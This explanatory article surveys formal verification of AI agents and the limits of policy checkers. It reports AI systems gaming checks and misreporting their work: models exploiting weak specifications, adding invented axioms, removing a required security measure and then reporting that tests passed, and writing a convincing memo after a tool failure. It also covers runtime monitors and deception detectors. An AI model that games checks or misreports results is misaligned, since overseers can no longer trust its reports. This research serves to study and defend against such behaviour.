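AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a new way to repair policies automatically. A customer writes test questions in ordinary language, and the system works out how to change the policy so that it passes them. This should catch the missing half of the refund rule if someone writes a test about a late complaint. But if a test is wrong, the system may change a correct rule to fit it.

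### Translations that are well-formed but wrong

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for AI agents, and describes translation as the main bottleneck.

Their clearest evidence is a test in which language models translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for describing a starting situation and a goal. GPT-4o produced well-formed PDDL 96.1 percent of the time, but only 24.8 percent of its translations meant the same as the original. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. A program can detect bad grammar by itself, but detecting a wrong meaning required a correct translation for comparison.

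Temporal logic gave better results. In one study, between 44.4 and 86.1 percent of translations were right, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

These figures don't transfer directly to company policies, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and many policy rules are simpler than a planning problem. Dantas and colleagues give the PDDL figures their lowest rating for certainty, as they do for seven of the nine main claims they assess. The exact numbers will likely change sooner than the underlying problem, which is that output can be grammatically valid but have the wrong meaning, because AI-written specifications for code have the same weakness.

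### Checking each action before it happens

An agent usually decides its next step after seeing the result of the last one, so it has no complete plan to verify in advance. Runtime monitoring instead checks each action just before the agent carries it out. Dantas and colleagues call it the most mature method. One such system checks each rule in milliseconds and has stopped more than 90 percent of unsafe actions by agents that run code.

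Monitoring usually covers one step or a few. Suppose refunds above $100 need a manager's approval, and an agent makes two refunds of $60 on the same order. A monitor that checks only the current refund allows both. To catch the second, the rule has to apply to the total refunded on the order, and the monitor has to keep track of that total.

The survey judges methods by five criteria, roughly as follows. A method should never approve a plan that breaks the specification (soundness), and it should be able to settle every case (completeness). It should also handle long plans (scalability), use formal terms that match what people mean by them (semantic grounding), and leave the agent able to do its job (utility preservation). None of the approaches reviewed meets all five, but a later check found ten eligible studies that the survey's search had missed.

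### The "verifier tax"

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agent stays useful, using τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change records, and it has a written policy to follow. It completes a task if the records end up as they should.

The researchers compared three designs. In the first, the agent acted directly. The second added a planning step and a verifier that reviewed each action for general mistakes. The third also gave the verifier the policy's rules. Two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks three times under each design, for a total of 2,970 runs. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, not a solver, so applying the rules and establishing the facts both depended on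 the model's judgement.

In one run, a customer asked for a full refund on a flight he said he had booked ten hours earlier. The policy allowed full refunds only within 24 hours of booking, and the booking record showed an older date. The agent was about to give the refund when the verifier stopped it, citing the record. The agent then correctly refused and passed the customer to a person.

In the best setting, the verifier stopped 94 percent of the actions that broke the policy, but very few tasks ended correctly and without a violation along the way. The table gives percentages of all runs for the first and third designs.

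| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, policy verifier | Completed safely, policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

In this study, safe success was the same or slightly higher with the policy verifier in all four settings, although the differences are small. These figures don't support Dantas and colleagues' summary of the study, which says that enforcement reduces safe success. The measurable drawback was more computing, because the agents with a policy verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

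The 94 percent probably leaves out actions that used identifiers from outside the records. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, where the researchers' audit found such identifiers in 93.7 percent of runs. If the figure included these, the verifier would have had to stop about 16 bad actions for each one it let through, but verifiers intervened little more than once per run on average. The likely reason is that the verifier's instructions were to approve every search for a customer's account, so it checked whether identification had taken place but not where the details had come from.

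Both models were far weaker than the best available in 2026, and they failed most tasks even without a verifier. Dantas and colleagues report a more encouraging result for Agent-C, which uses a solver to steer the model towards an action the rules allow while it is still writing one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent and task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 percent, so exact checking doesn't have to make an agent less useful. However, compliance was measured against the formal rules, so it would still be 100 percent if one of them mistranslated the policy.

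### Small questions, combined by logic

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reviews what an agent has done and explicitly separates rules from facts. A language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions and answers any that a program can't answer directly from the record. The verification language Dafny and a solver then combine the answers into a verdict.

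In the researchers' example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The $750 total is within budget, but the hotel stay starts a day early, so the verdict is "unsafe".

The verdict is right, but the formula doesn't match the user's request. It requires the hotel booking to start on or after the arrival date, so a booking from 20 March would pass and leave the traveller without a room for four nights. The solver applied the formula correctly and could not have found this error.

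Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on seven AI agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 answering the small questions. The table compares FormalJudge's average accuracy across the agents with the accuracy of the same model when it judges alone and when it writes its own checking program in Python.

| Test | Model alone | Model with Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
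| Following a user's constraints | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Detecting deception | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge also worked when a much smaller model answered the questions. That model detected deception by an agent about ten times its size more than 90 percent of the time.

The deception test shows why it helps to split a judgment into small questions. An agent had to summarise a report, but its file reader failed and it wrote a convincing memo anyway. The model judging alone classed the agent's behaviour as honest. FormalJudge instead used three questions, which were whether a tool had failed, whether the agent had given a substantial answer and whether it had admitted any problem. The answers were yes, yes and no, which its formula classes as deception.

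But the same formula would flag an honest agent whose file reader failed once and worked on the second attempt, if the agent then wrote an accurate memo that didn't mention the failure.

Two features of the tests make the results look better than they are. The researchers created the deception cases by breaking the agents' tools, and their expected verdict was "deceptive" whenever an agent gave a substantial answer without admitting the problem. FormalJudge applies almost the same formula, so the 93.7 percent mainly measures how well a model answers the small questions. In the other two tests, the reference verdicts came at least partly from language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself.

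It is also unclear how much the proof contributes. Once the answers are fixed, the solver only has to check whether one formula is true, which a few lines of ordinary code could do equally well. In the Python comparison, the model wrote its own script instead of using FormalJudge's questions. The gain may therefore come mostly from asking small questions.

Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes split up a request wrongly or misread what the agent had done, and the proof does not cover either step.

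### Exact rules and judged facts

Suppose a refund depends on five facts, and a language model gets each one right 97 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, about 14 percent of cases will have at least one wrong fact. Some of these errors won't change the outcome, but even a perfect solver can't correct them.

Taking facts from records helps more. If the delivery date, the price and the number of earlier refunds come from an accurate database, the model has to judge only two facts, and the number of affected customers falls to about 590. The database can still be wrong, for example if the courier marked the kettle as delivered a day before it arrived. But the shop can check that without interpreting anyone's words.

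Exact rules still have advantages. Two customers with the same facts get the same verdict, which isn't guaranteed when a language model judges each whole conversation. The shop can change 30 days to 60 in one place. When a fact is missing, the solver can report that the answer depends on it, so the chatbot can ask the customer. Robodebt instead presumed an answer when people didn't reply. A customer who loses can also see that the system set *reported_in_time* to false and point to her message of 20 March.

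How much these advantages matter depends on the policy. A mortgage application may involve dozens of interacting conditions, which people and language models easily lose track of. But if a shop refuses refunds for damage beyond "reasonable wear", the language model makes nearly the whole decision when it sets the one variable for whether the wear was reasonable, and the solver has almost nothing left to do.

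## What happens when work is shaped to pass a formal checker

A shop's staff may never notice that their refund rule doesn't forbid late refunds, because they know what the rule is for. The gap matters much more when an AI system searches a huge number of possible answers for one that passes the checker. If an answer that exploits the gap is easier to find than one that serves the rule's purpose, the search will probably reach it first.

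Goodhart's law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, attributes this breakdown to optimisation, which amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want.

### Four ways a measure can fail

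Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, all of which can affect formally checked work.

Suppose a developer picks the best of fifty proof-writing models by benchmark score, and some of the benchmark's formal statements are easier than the problems they stand for. The top score will reflect luck with those statements as well as skill. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and model it as M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G is the real goal. If skill and luck vary by the same amount and both follow a bell curve, a model that scores ten points above average is on average only five points better in skill. This effect occurs with any inexact measure, but it is fairly mild because the top scorer is still likely to be better than most.

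Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. In ordinary traffic, a longer gap to the car in front makes driving safer. But a car designed to maximise that gap would crawl along the motorway, where faster traffic might run into it.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes a measure's value without changing whatever made it a good sign. Suppose programs with machine-checked proofs have had few bugs mainly because only very careful teams bothered to write proofs. A law that required every supplier to prove some property would then produce many more proofs without making teams more careful.

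Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with a different goal. A contractor who writes the specifications and is paid for each verified function could require only that each function return a number. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a possibly untrue story in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. AI training can have a similar effect without any intent to deceive, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the language models in its experiments too weak for adversarial strategies, but considered it plausible that later models would be capable of them.

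The damage from optimising a measure depends on how often it differs from the goal by a very large amount. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that if extreme differences are not rare enough, optimising the measure too far can harm the goal rather than just fail to help it. A missing clause in a specification can create an extreme difference that nobody would find by accident.

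### Every claim decided within ten days

A government might require its benefit office to decide every claim within ten days of registering it. This rule is easy to write in temporal logic, but a program that refuses every claim as soon as it arrives satisfies it. The proof is about as short as the one for the sorting program that returned an empty list.

The government can add requirements to rule this out. In the table, the office receives 1,000 claims. Of these, 700 are valid, but 200 of the valid claims are missing a document that the claimant forgot to send. Each row keeps the requirements from the rows above it.

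| Requirement added | What the office can still do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decide every claim within ten days of registering it | Refuse every claim | 700 valid claims refused |
| Approve every claim whose file proves it valid | Approve every claim | 300 invalid claims paid |
| Refuse every other claim | Refuse anyone whose file is incomplete | 200 valid claims refused |
| Ask for missing documents before refusing | Ask on the tenth morning and refuse that afternoon | Up to 200 valid claims refused |
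| Allow at least five days for a reply | Leave claims unregistered for months | 1,000 people waiting, no claim officially late |
| Count the ten days from the claim's arrival | Make the claim form hard to find | People who give up never appear in the figures |

Each requirement closes a gap that somebody has noticed. Most human staff wouldn't refuse every claim to meet a deadline, because they know what benefits are for and would expect complaints. The original ten-day rule might therefore work quite well in an ordinary office but fail badly as the only target for an automated search.

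Adding requirements can also make the specification impossible to meet. Some claimants need a medical report that takes three weeks. If the government forbids the office to decide a claim while the claimant is waiting for a report, no office can obey both this rule and the ten-day limit. A tool like the one that compared the care robot's fire and fall rules could detect the conflict, but people would have to resolve it. They might pause the ten-day limit while the office waits for a document, but the office could then delay decisions by repeatedly asking for more documents.

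### Programs that return zero

AI developers now often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scoring program is a proof checker, any weakness in the specification becomes part of what the model learns.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis supervised by Tegmark, Tan (2026) trained a model to write verified programs in Dafny, using tasks adapted from a collection of programming problems. The model's score on held-out tasks rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but the verified answers were often short, and the model increasingly repeated the same few patterns.

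Tan then read the model's answers to five of the held-out problems. In one, about packing cowbells into boxes, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model's program simply called it.

The cowbell program would be useless, while the farm program gives the right answer. The farm specification failed only as a training exercise, because it contained what the model was supposed to work out. Five problems are too few to estimate how much of the 58.1 percent came from such gaps.

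To fix this, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each task on how faithful its specification was, how much of the solution it gave away and how difficult it was. Of the 677 tasks from the original source, 196 passed the filter. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the other 481 were not necessarily faulty. With the same kind of training on a filtered set drawn from several sources, the score peaked at about 25 percent and later fell to about 10 percent. In later training, Tan also penalised the model for changing the specification or bypassing verification.

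Models can also learn to write specifications that don't constrain the program. *SpecRL* (2026) describes training a model to write specifications for existing programs. A postcondition that is always true allows any output, and a precondition that is never true excludes every input. Either can pass the verifier and so receive a higher reward than a serious attempt that fails. The developers therefore gave both a reward of zero.

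Proof-writing models can also pass a checker without proving the intended theorem. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Meituan's LongCat team (2026) added checks for proofs that altered the theorem or relied on axioms the model had invented.

A system can also satisfy a faulty statement without altering anything. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that an AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of Problem 124, one of many posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, but nobody noticed until people read Aristotle's trivial proof and were surprised by how easy it was. They would be less likely to notice a trivial step among millions of lines.

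The same thing happens outside proof assistants. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examines tasks in which a model should find a general rule that explains some examples. Models trained on verifiable rewards sometimes satisfied the verifier without finding one, for instance by relying on facts about the individual examples.

### When the checker is at fault

Some invalid proofs pass because of a bug in the software around the kernel. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university mathematics competition. Some of the model's proofs compiled and passed the usual scan for gaps but still depended on an unproved assumption.

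Vamshi and Yang found these proofs by checking which axioms each one used. The audit removed 4 proofs when the model had 32 attempts at each problem and 8 when it had 128. With a search program guiding the attempts, it removed 11 and 19. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the higher counts to the search program. The counts are substantial for this benchmark, where another model of similar size solved only 18 to 36 of the 659 problems.

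Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three earlier false successes by DeepSeek's models to a bug in older versions of Lean. A command that searches for proofs could report success even though the kernel had not checked a complete proof. Lean's developers have fixed the bug.

Checkers that run tests instead of verifying proofs have more such weaknesses. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a checker may run only the tests a model can see, or treat a program's printed output as evidence that it works. Either flaw could reward code that doesn't do the task. The paper recommends attacking the checker with generated inputs, as in fuzz testing, before using it for training.

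A fault in a checker is comparatively easy to deal with, because one repair protects everyone and people can recheck old proofs with the repaired version. Extra kernels would not help with the cowbell program, because its proof is valid. To catch a faulty specification, somebody has to compare each specification with the original problem.

Software can do part of this work. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five mathematical benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the tool proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. Many problems appear in more than one version, so these figures don't give an error rate.

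The automatic checks can't check whether a formal statement has the intended meaning, so the researchers also tested language models on 92 problems with known faults. GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct, so a reviewer who relied on it would spend most of their time on false alarms.

### Is a kernel harder to game than a set of tests?

When ARIA changed the direction of its Safeguarded AI programme in November 2025, Dalrymple argued that a trusted kernel's feedback is much harder for an AI system to exploit than test results, because the system must prove its program correct in all cases, not just those the tests cover.

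Three tests of a program that should add up the whole numbers from 1 to n might check that it returns 1 for n = 1, 6 for n = 3 and 55 for n = 10. A program that stores these three answers and returns 0 for everything else would pass. It could not pass a proof checker that required the result to be n(n + 1)/2 for every n, because it returns 0 instead of 3 for n = 2.

Experiments with impossible tasks also support Dalrymple. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) discuss coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that no honest solution passes. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheats on 81 percent of such tasks. In one example, an agent removed a security measure that the task had told it to keep, then reported that all tests passed. By contrast, when Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two proof-writing models 20 formal statements that were impossible to prove,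 neither model got any past the checker. The comparison is rough because those models were much smaller and could not change the statements, but the difference is in the direction Dalrymple would expect.

But his argument assumes that the specification is right. If the specification for the adding program required only that the result not be negative, a program that always returned 0 would pass the proof checker and fail all three tests. The same is true of the cowbell program, which any test with a positive answer would have caught. A kernel makes it very hard to fake a proof, but it doesn't protect against a poor choice of what to prove. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the specification out of the system's control, as DeepMind did for Signal, and by running ordinary tests.

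A kernel can also check for contradictions between a task's description and its tests before an agent starts work. In Biyani and Dvijotham's system, an AI agent translates the description into a Lean specification without seeing the tests, because it might otherwise copy a faulty test's mistake into the specification. A second agent translates the tests, and Lean then checks whether any program could satisfy both.

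With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard found about 57 percent of the planted contradictions and proved 51.1 percent. It wrongly cleared 8.1 percent of the faulty tasks and left 34.9 percent undecided. The same model, asked to judge the tasks directly, found slightly more, about 60 percent, but wrongly cleared all the rest. SpecGuard's main advantage is therefore that it more often leaves a faulty task undecided instead of approving it. But it raised false alarms on 6.0 percent of sound tasks, compared with 2.3 percent for the model alone.

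Like other formal proofs, its proofs apply only to the formal statements, which may not match the original task and tests. The researchers inspected 60 of the proofs and found that 52 represented both faithfully. In the other eight, Lean had correctly proved a contradiction between formal statements that didn't fully match the originals.

### Specifications that a system can fully meet

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that can be satisfied completely, so that the pressure to optimise stops once they are met. The ten-day limit has this property. If the target were instead to decide claims as fast as possible, an office would always have a reason to go faster, even past the point where anyone could read the claims. A fixed limit therefore helps against extremal Goodhart, in which a system optimises so hard that it leaves the range of ordinary behaviour.

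But a system can also fully meet the ten-day limit by refusing every claim. If it can stop once it finds an acceptable solution, it matters which one it finds. The remedy works well if every acceptable solution is good, as with sorting numbers, where the full specification allows only one output. It may also work if the system tends to choose ordinary solutions, as human staff do. It works badly if training favours the easiest solution, because the easiest way to meet an incomplete specification may be to leave out whatever the specification omits.

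An upper limit on a measure doesn't prevent over-optimisation if no working system can reach it. The probability that a delivery drone flies for a year without hitting anyone can't exceed 1, but no working drone can make it exactly 1. A system that tried to maximise this probability could always improve it by flying the drone less, and might end up leaving it on the ground. Requiring a probability of at least 0.9999 lets the system stop earlier, provided a drone in normal use can achieve it.

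Pressure can also come from a goal outside the specification. In the driving example with gentler braking, the minimum safe gap was 79.1 metres. A cautious driver might leave 100 metres. A company that wants its cars to arrive as early as possible might program them to keep exactly 79.1 metres whenever a longer gap would delay them. The cars would meet the specification but would have no margin if the vehicle in front braked harder than the model assumed. Engineers can build a margin into the required gap, but when choosing it they have to assume that the cars will keep only the required gap.

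### The pull towards checkable tasks

Training on verifiable rewards also affects which tasks AI systems become good at. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. This is a rule of thumb, but the reasoning is sound for training that depends on scoring many attempts. A proof checker can score thousands of attempts by the same standard, whereas judging whether a letter to a bereaved claimant is considerate takes a person's time, and two people may disagree.

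Companies therefore have a reason to look for checkable tasks. ARIA says leading AI companies are eager for difficult new tasks to train their models on, and it plans to release its verification tools openly so that these companies can use them. If the plan succeeds, AI should get better at producing verified software, which would make the tools more useful and encourage more work of the same kind.

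Something similar can happen within a single task. In a later experiment, Tan gave a larger model up to four attempts at each problem and showed it the verifier's error messages. During training, the share of its attempts that compiled rose from roughly 5 to 67 percent, while the share that passed verification rose from 1 or 2 percent to about 10. Some gap is expected, because a program has to compile before it can pass. But the training also gave a small reward for compiling alone, and the model mostly learned to write programs that compiled.

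The pull would matter less if skill at checkable tasks carried over to others. That is plausible, since planning a long proof and planning a research project both require breaking a large problem into parts. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* offers a little evidence, in that after extensive training on formal proofs, the model performed about as well at ordinary reasoning as an earlier model from the same team. But the developers had mixed in conversation, coding and other general material to preserve those abilities, so the result doesn't show the effect of the proof training alone. The ordinary reasoning tests also included mathematics and coding, where answers are much easier to check than whether a letter is considerate.

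A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one with proof tasks and one without, and have experts compare their work on a task such as advising benefit claimants, without telling the experts which copy wrote which advice. This would show whether the skill gained from proof tasks had carried over, but only to the extent that the experts agreed on what good advice is.

Biyani and Dvijotham cite 2025 research by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that models that learned to exploit their rewards in training could go on to misbehave more broadly, including by interfering with safety mechanisms. If so, a weak specification in a training exercise could do harm far beyond it.

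Organisations face a similar choice about where to spend their money. Suppose AI and a proof checker reduce the cost of calculating a benefit award from £40 to £1, while an hour spent helping a confused claimant still costs £40. An office with 1,000 claims would save £39,000, which could pay for 975 more hours of this help, which no program can check. But if the government judges the office only by whether it meets the ten-day limit, the extra help would not improve its official figures, so the office would gain nothing by paying for it.

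## Which tasks have been recast, and what was left out

A benefit office that wants to hand work to AI and a proof checker needs to know which of its tasks are suitable. Earlier attempts give some guidance, and the table shows what a program checked in each and what people had to supply.

| Task | Property checked | Facts assumed | Who set the value-laden terms | What stayed outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
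| Signal's encryption | Secrecy and authentication, including after some thefts of keys | Models of the processor and Linux; strong building blocks | Cryptographers, over decades | Timing attacks, the rest of the app, who owns a key |
| 123 open-source libraries | No crash, memory error or failed assertion on inputs under 64 MB | Models of Linux and RISC-V | Programmers who wrote the fuzz tests | Whether the output is right, unless a test asserts it |
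| Riemann hypothesis | A one-line theorem | Mathlib's definitions and three axioms | Nobody, because it has none | Whether people understand the proof |
| Following another car | The car never runs into the one ahead | Response time, braking limits, correct measurements | Researchers, who want regulators to do it | Junctions, and anything the sensors miss |
| Care robot | The robot can obey all its rules together | It recognises falls and refusals | Ethicists, lawyers and users | Exceptions nobody listed |
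| British citizenship | The Act's rules make a person a citizen | The user's answers about births and parents | Parliament and officials | Whether someone has "good character" |
| French family benefits | The finished program follows the Catala code | The household's details | Lawmakers | Whether the code follows the statute |
| DNA orders | No part of the order matches a list | The list contains the dangerous sequences | Governments and the list's curators | Unlisted hazards and the customer's plans |
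| Refund chatbot | The reply follows from the rule and the facts | A language model's reading of the conversation | The shop | Whether a remark about a noise reported a fault |

These results differ in strength. A DNA check compares one order with a list, while the Signal proof covers every attacker its model allows. There is no result for power grids because ARIA cancelled the phase in which teams would have attempted proofs.

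### What the successful cases share

The strongest results concern tasks with a closed interface, where a specification can list every channel through which anything relevant enters or leaves. An image library takes in and produces bytes, and a requirement that it never crash concerns only what happens inside the computer. A chatbot also takes in and produces text, but whether its advice does harm depends on what the reader does next, so its interface is not closed if the requirement is that its advice do no harm.

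A task is also easier to recast if people agree on what counts as correct before anyone writes a specification. Cryptographers already agreed on what forward secrecy meant. The 52 programmers who automated a speed limit disagreed about what counted as one offence, even though they had only numbers to deal with.

A formal check also requires access to the relevant facts. A date of birth is on a certificate, but Robodebt had only annual pay figures for a benefit that depended on fortnightly income.

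If some facts are uncertain, a limit on them may be enough for a formal check. For example, a limit on how hard the driver ahead can brake lets a car calculate a safe following distance. Nobody has a comparable limit on what a newly designed protein might do in the body.

Writing the specification takes time. DeepMind's team spent most of its effort on this, starting from documents Signal had already published. FormalJudge generates a new specification for each request, and the one for the Paris trip omitted part of what the user had asked for.

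These features come from looking back at about ten cases, so they are a checklist rather than a tested theory. Engineers can supply some of them. A locked DNA synthesiser creates a closed interface, and a company can pay for more time. It is much harder to engineer agreement about values or to obtain a fact that nobody has recorded.

### Eight proposed applications

Dalrymple and colleagues outline eight applications of guaranteed safe AI, each with a specification and a world model. These are sketches and shouldn't be expected to include finished formulas. Some already contain a property that an engineer could formalise, while others restate the goal in English.

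| Application | Specification, in brief | How formal it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code translation | The new program does what the old one did, without certain kinds of security flaw | Formal property | Inputs on which the old program misbehaves |
| Self-driving cars | A ranked rulebook, plus a smaller one for a backup system | Formal framework that needs rules | Perception and busy junctions |
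| Household robots | Do varied chores without harming anyone | Goal in English | Defining harm and modelling people |
| Medical diagnosis | Find the disease and recommend effective treatment | Goal in English | Nobody knows the right answer in advance |
| Data centres | Share out computing efficiently, legally and securely | Partly formal | Defining "efficiently" |
| Rebuilding old software | Do what the old code was meant to do, without bugs | Formal once someone states the intention | Old code doesn't reveal the intention |
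| DNA screening | Reject harmful sequences and accept beneficial ones | Goal in English; a list check can replace part of it | Predicting what a sequence does |
| Climate | Keep the climate stable and the ecosystem healthy | Goal in English | One planet, and no agreed target |

Code translation has all five features. If C is the old program and R the new one, the main requirement is that R(x) = C(x) for every permitted input x, which can be stated without saying what the program is for.

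Even when a new program is required to behave identically to an old one, someone has to decide which behavior to preserve. Suppose the old program sends back as much of a message as the sender requests, without checking the message's length. Someone who sends 5 bytes and asks for 500 gets back those 5 and the next 495 bytes in memory. An equivalent program would have the same security flaw, so engineers who want the new program to refuse such requests have to exclude them from the equivalence requirement, an exclusion few programmers would dispute.

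Rebuilding old software is harder, because the code shows what a program does but not which parts of its behaviour are mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues list autoformalisation as the world model for this application, but autoformalisation is a way to obtain a specification rather than a description of the program's surroundings. The result therefore still depends on whether the software's owners know what they want.

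For household robots, the specification forbids harm to people, but the world model covers only homes, chores and the robot's own constraints. Proving that a robot meets this specification would also require modeling the people, for example by assuming a limit on how fast they move.

A data centre can count the computing that each customer uses, so a legal cap is easy to check. But a customer could stay under the cap by running half the job in another company's data centre.

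A government could replace the goal of a "stable" climate with a limit on the average global temperature. That would be exact, but a plan could meet the limit and still disrupt the monsoon. Countries would also disagree about the limit, and nobody could test the plan at full scale before carrying it out.

### A dose limit and a diagnosis

Medicine includes tasks of both kinds. Dalrymple and colleagues count medical device software among the areas where engineers routinely write safety specifications. One example is an infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a patient's vein. Suppose the patient can press a button for 1 mg of a painkiller, and the doctor has set a limit of 6 mg an hour.

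The specification requires that the patient receive no more than 6 mg in any 60-minute period. A limit per clock hour would be too weak, because the pump could give 6 mg just before one o'clock and another 6 mg just after. The specification also requires the pump to give each requested dose if the limit allows it, because otherwise a pump that never gave anything would pass.

The software keeps a list of the doses from the last 60 minutes and gives a new one only if the total stays at or below 6 mg. The proof needs only one step, which shows that if the total is within the limit before the patient presses the button, it is within the limit afterwards. Between presses, the total can only fall.

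The proof assumes the syringe contains what its label says. If a nurse loads a solution five times as concentrated, the patient could receive 30 mg in an hour while the pump records 6 mg. The proof also takes the doctor's limit as given, though 6 mg may be too much for a frail patient.

The requirement that a diagnosis name the disease the patient has is easy to write in logic, but a program would already need the correct diagnosis to check it. A checker for a sorting program can test whether the numbers are in order, but nothing in a diagnosis shows that it is right. Effective treatment is hard to define, because one patient may want to live as long as possible and another may care more about avoiding side effects.

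Parts of medical work can be recast in checkable form. A checker could block any prescription for a drug that the patient's record lists as an allergy. A hospital could also estimate a limit on the AI's error rate by comparing its answers with diagnoses that later tests confirmed. That limit would come from testing rather than proof, and would apply only to patients similar to those tested.

### When exact definitions of fairness conflict

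Some value-laden terms can be defined exactly in several ways. Suppose a program handles 1,000 benefit claims from each of two groups and selects for inspection those that may contain serious errors. Half of group A's claims contain errors, compared with 20 percent of group B's. The program treats the groups equally in two respects. In both groups, 80 percent of the claims it selects contain errors (a precision of 0.8), and it overlooks 20 percent of the claims with errors (a miss rate of 0.2).

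| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors | 500 | 200 |
| Selected, with errors | 400 | 160 |
| Selected, without errors | 100 | 40 |
| All claims without errors | 500 | 800 |
| **False-positive rate** | **20%** | **5%** |

People in group A who filled in the form correctly are four times as likely to face an inspection as those in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that this follows from an identity. If p is the share of claims with errors, then:

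false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

The last two factors are the same for both groups, so if p differs between them, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the program never selects a correct claim or never finds an error.

The office could make the false-positive rates equal by giving up something else. If it wrongly selected 20 percent of group B's correct claims, as it does for group A, it would affect 160 people instead of 40, and precision for group B would fall to 50 percent. If it instead reduced group A's rate to 5 percent and kept precision at 80 percent, it would find only 100 of that group's 500 errors.

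A checker could enforce any one of these definitions of fairness. A solver could also show that no useful but imperfect program meets all of them, just as a model checker found the conflict between the care robot's fire and fall rules. Formalising the definitions therefore shows that people must choose between them, but not which one to choose. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) calls disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", though it notes that people accept voting as one way to manage such disagreement.

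The error shares are also assumptions. If inspectors looked more closely at group A in the past, they may have found more of its errors, and the program would use a misleading value of p.

### What the impossibility theorems show

Some critics doubt that formal checking can work even with a perfect specification, because mathematicians have proved limits on what any checker can do. The best known is Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

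*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical program that checks the even numbers above 2 one by one and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, the program never opens the safe. Searches up to 4 billion billion have found no exception, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody can show that the program will keep the safe closed.

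A checker that was right about every such program could solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it in all cases. For a ban such as "never open the safe", a checker can catch every violation by running the program and waiting. It can't confirm every safe program, since the next step might always open the safe. Pérez-Acle proves that the problem is worse for the requirement that a program eventually answer every request. A program that has answered a thousand requests may ignore the next one, and an answer that hasn't arrived may only be slow, so no checker can confirm every good program or every bad one.

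He also shows how to build a program that never opens the safe but that a given sound checker can't certify. The program searches for a proof that the checker certifies it, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the checker did certify the program, the program would find a proof and open the safe, so a sound checker can't certify it. The search therefore never succeeds, and the safe stays closed.

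A sound checker must therefore reject some safe programs or leave them undecided, but developers can still write programs it accepts. For example, a developer could make the Goldbach program stop at one million, and a checker could then run it to the end. Linux already has a verifier that rejects small programs meant to run inside its kernel if it can't prove them safe, so programmers write ones it can. The theorem matters more when someone has to judge other people's programs and can't ask for changes.

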